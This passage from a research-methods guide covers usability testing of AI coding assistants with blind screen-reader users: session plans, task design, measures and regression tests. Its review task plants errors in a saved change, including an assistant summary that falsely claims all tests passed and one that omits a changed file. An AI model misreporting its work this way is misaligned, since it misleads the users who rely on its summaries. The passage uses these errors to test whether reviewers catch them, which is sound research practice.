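A sighted comparison group can show which failures are specific to using a screen reader, if it matches the screen-reader users more closely than the engineers who tried out Chen and colleagues' tasks did. The two groups need similar experience with programming and with the assistant, and the same tutorial, time limit and rules about help. The Scottish Government's *Usability testing with disabled and non-disabled people* says teams can run the same usability tests with everyone, adapting sessions where necessary.

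The two groups' results should stay separate. *Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research* cites a warning from Mack and colleagues against adding non-disabled participants to enlarge a small sample of disabled people.

If money is short, the sighted group is the part to drop. If the screen reader doesn't announce a request for approval, a team can fix that without knowing how many sighted people would have seen the request.

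### Running the sessions

Participants should use their own computers, which have the speech rate, shortcuts and add-ons they depend on. On an unfamiliar machine, the test would partly measure how well they cope without these. Their setups may all differ, so the researcher has to record the software versions and settings of each. Giving participants a separate practice project is also safer, because sharing a screen could reveal their employer's code.

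In remote sessions, the researcher needs to hear the screen reader and see which keys the participant presses. Chen and colleagues asked participants to turn on VS Code's screencast mode, which shows each key press on screen.

The General Services Administration suggests sessions of about 90 minutes, including setup and breaks, with two or three a day. At that rate, eight people take three or four days. A session might go like this:

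- **Setup and consent:** 15 minutes. People's own equipment can take time to set up, as GOV.UK's *Running research sessions with disabled people* warns.
- **Introduction and practice:** 15 minutes. People who are new to AI assistants will need a longer, paid practice session a few days earlier.
- **Live task:** 30 minutes of working with the assistant.
- **Break:** 5 minutes.
- **Review task:** 15 minutes of checking a change the assistant has already made.
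- **Discussion:** 10 minutes to go back over the difficult moments.

The NHS, Britain's health service, advises researchers new to this kind of work to pair up with someone who has done it before, and to tell participants that they can take a break or stop at any time.

A second session after two weeks of ordinary use would show which problems disappear with practice. Chen and colleagues interviewed participants again after two weeks but didn't give them another task.

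### Writing tasks that need a person

The live task must be hard enough that the assistant is unlikely to get everything right in one attempt, or the participant will have nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues had to make published tasks harder for this reason, and such tasks will become more difficult to write as models improve.

One way around this is to give the participant a fact the model can't infer. For example, a file of numbers might make sense whether each customer is a row or a column, and only the participant is told which is right. A good assistant would ask rather than guess. When Copilot guessed wrongly in Chen and colleagues' study, the code still ran, and the participant noticed the mistake only when she read the code carefully afterwards.

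Before the study, the researcher can give the assistant the task 20 times without a participant. If it produces a perfect result in most runs, the task is too easy.

The live task will still vary, because the same request can produce good code for one participant and bad code for the next. The review task avoids this by giving everyone the same saved change. The researcher lets the assistant edit a small project and then adds three errors, for example:

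- a comparison that uses `>` where it needs `>=`
- a changed file that the assistant's summary doesn't mention
- a summary that says all the tests passed, although the terminal shows that one failed

The participant decides which changes to accept. Most should be correct, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. The saved reply also has to appear in the assistant's real interface, since a plain text file would leave out the announcements and movements of keyboard focus that the study is meant to test.

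The live task shows whether people can give instructions and recover from problems, while the review task gives a fair count of the errors they miss.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Completion without help | The result passes tests that the participant hasn't seen, and the moderator hasn't helped |
| Review time | Minutes from the arrival of a reply until the participant accepts it, rejects it or asks for something else |
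| Moderator interventions | Each time the moderator gives information or does something for the participant, and why |
| Errors accepted without notice | Errors the participant accepts and doesn't mention when the moderator asks about any doubts |
| Knowledge of the changes | The participant says which files the assistant changed and what each change does |

The last question has to come before any discussion of the results. Someone can accept a correct change without knowing what it does, and will then have trouble maintaining the code.

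Review time is hard to interpret alone, because a short time may mean that reviewing is easy or that the participant gave up on it. One person in Chen and colleagues' study found it so awkward to review replies in Cline, another coding assistant, that he often just accepted its suggestions, which would have made his review time short. He then read the files and tested the code, but found it harder to notice what had changed.

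The moderator also needs a rule about when to help. They could wait until the participant asks or has made no progress for three minutes, then give the smallest hint that lets them continue. After a hint, the task no longer counts as completed without help, but continuing it can still reveal later barriers.

Counting only requests for help could make a bad interface look good. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which more than 60% of blind and partially sighted programmers were reluctant to ask sighted colleagues for help, because they felt they had to prove that their sight didn't affect their ability to code. Some test participants may be just as reluctant to ask a sighted moderator.

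These measures conflict with W3C's advice to have participants think aloud and to keep the facilitator closely involved. That advice suits a search for barriers, but it is hard to talk while listening to a screen reader, and if the facilitator helps, the researcher can't tell what the person would have managed alone. The researcher can collect the measures and still learn about barriers by letting participants work quietly first, then going back over the difficult moments with them and asking what they heard and expected.

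### Two assistants with the same benchmark score

Suppose a researcher tests two assistants, each with a different group of eight screen-reader users. Both assistants solve 80% of the tasks on a coding benchmark. In the review task, each participant checks a change with three planted errors and three changed files, so each group has 24 errors to find and 24 files to describe. These results are invented:

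| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| People who completed the live task without help | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Median review time in the live task | 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Moderator interventions | 3 | 15 |
| Planted errors accepted without notice | 5 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Changed files described correctly | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The benchmark scores don't show these differences, but the table is weaker evidence for ranking the assistants than it looks. If the assistants were equally easy to use and eight of the 16 people completed the task, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 to 2 about 13% of the time. The 24 planted errors were also split among only eight reviewers, so one careless reviewer could account for three of the misses.

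Ranking assistants reliably requires far more participants. If two assistants' true completion rates were 75% and 55%, a study would need roughly 90 people per assistant for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That single comparison would take about 180 people, more than half the 338 Program-L members who had ever posted a message in its archive.

The reasons for the moderator's 15 interventions are more useful. If nine of them happened because assistant B didn't announce that it was waiting for approval, the company knows what to fix. It doesn't need a significance test to show that the barrier exists, because the recording shows people waiting when they should have responded. A report on a study this small should list each barrier, how many people met it, and what it prevented them from doing.

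### When the product keeps changing

An assistant can change during the study. Claude Code went from version 2.1.207 to 2.1.212 in the week of 13 to 17 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026*. Researchers should turn off automatic updates and, where possible, request a dated version of the model. If the company can change the model without notice, researchers can send the model the same set of requests before the first session and after the last. A large difference in the replies would suggest that the early and late participants used different models.

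The company may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready. The findings about the interface will probably stay useful longer, because a new model doesn't fix a panel that never announces its replies. Counts of missed errors depend more on the model, since they change with the length and clarity of its replies. If researchers keep the saved change from the review task, a later study can give people the same errors in a new interface.

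The supply of participants is a harder limit. If the makers of ten assistants each tested with eight blind programmers every three months, they would need to fill 320 places a year, nearly as many as the people who had posted on Program-L. Many blind programmers don't use the list, but the same willing people could easily be asked repeatedly. Companies can reduce the burden by fixing obvious faults before testing and by publishing what they find, so that others don't need the same people to find it again.

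### How often to test

A company can't run user tests for every release, and doesn't need to:

| When | Method | What it can find in a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | Automated checker and tests | Nameless buttons, invalid ARIA, and the return of barriers that the team has already fixed |
| When the interface changes | Expert audit | Controls that don't work from the keyboard, lost focus, missing announcements |
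| At major changes to how people work with the assistant | User testing | Messages people don't notice, errors they miss, and controls they can't find |

A new agent mode or a new way of approving changes would justify user testing. A new model might too, even if the interface stays the same. The team could first compare the old and new models' replies to the same requests. If the new replies are twice as long or no longer have headings, two or three screen-reader users could try them before release.

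The checker and audit should come before the user sessions. The General Services Administration gives the example of a product that handles keyboard focus so badly that a screen-reader user can't start the test. A sighted tester with a keyboard could find that problem in a minute, without wasting a participant's time.

A team testing a terminal assistant has to write its own checks, since axe-core needs a web page. A program could record everything the assistant prints in screen reader mode and fail the release if the assistant repeats a message or moves the cursor back to redraw one.

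W3C says that informal evaluations throughout development are more effective than a single formal test at the end. GitHub found that 48% of the issues in its accessibility audits could have been prevented at the design stage. Early tests can also require little work. For example, before anyone builds a new approval step, a designer could read its planned screen-reader announcements aloud to a blind programmer and ask what the programmer would do next.

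GitHub already tests its products continuously against set expectations and interviews people who use assistive technology. For its research on command-line tools, GitHub recruited seven people with Fable's help for one-hour interviews. Some said they copied a program's output into another editor to make it easier to navigate, and a JAWS user wanted errors to appear right above where he was working. GitHub used the findings in Copilot CLI. Interviews like these help a team choose realistic tasks, but the team still has to watch people work.

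Between studies, users' reports can reveal new barriers. According to GitHub's *Continuous AI for accessibility* (2025), the company's accessibility feedback had no clear place to go for years because one report might involve several teams. Copilot now analyses each report and fills in about 80% of the details needed to track it. GitHub says that this has cut the time to resolve issues by 62%, and that 89% of them close within 90 days. However, an assistant may have changed several times in 90 days, and closing an issue doesn't prove that the person who reported it can now do the task.

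Where possible, the team should also write an automated test for each barrier it has fixed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, VS Code went back to announcing "Progress" after Copilot had asked for approval, which made it unclear that Copilot was waiting for the user. A test for that fault could work like this:

1. Start NVDA and ask the assistant to do something that requires approval.
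2. Record what NVDA says for 30 seconds without responding.
3. Fail the release if NVDA doesn't announce the request, or if it says "Progress" afterwards.
4. Press the shortcut for approval, and fail the release if the command doesn't run.

The undo button that participants couldn't find is harder to turn into an automated test. A program can confirm that the button exists and has a name, but not that people will look for it in their own message. After moving the button, the team would have to run another round of user testing, include a mistake that participants need to undo, and see whether anyone finds the button without help.
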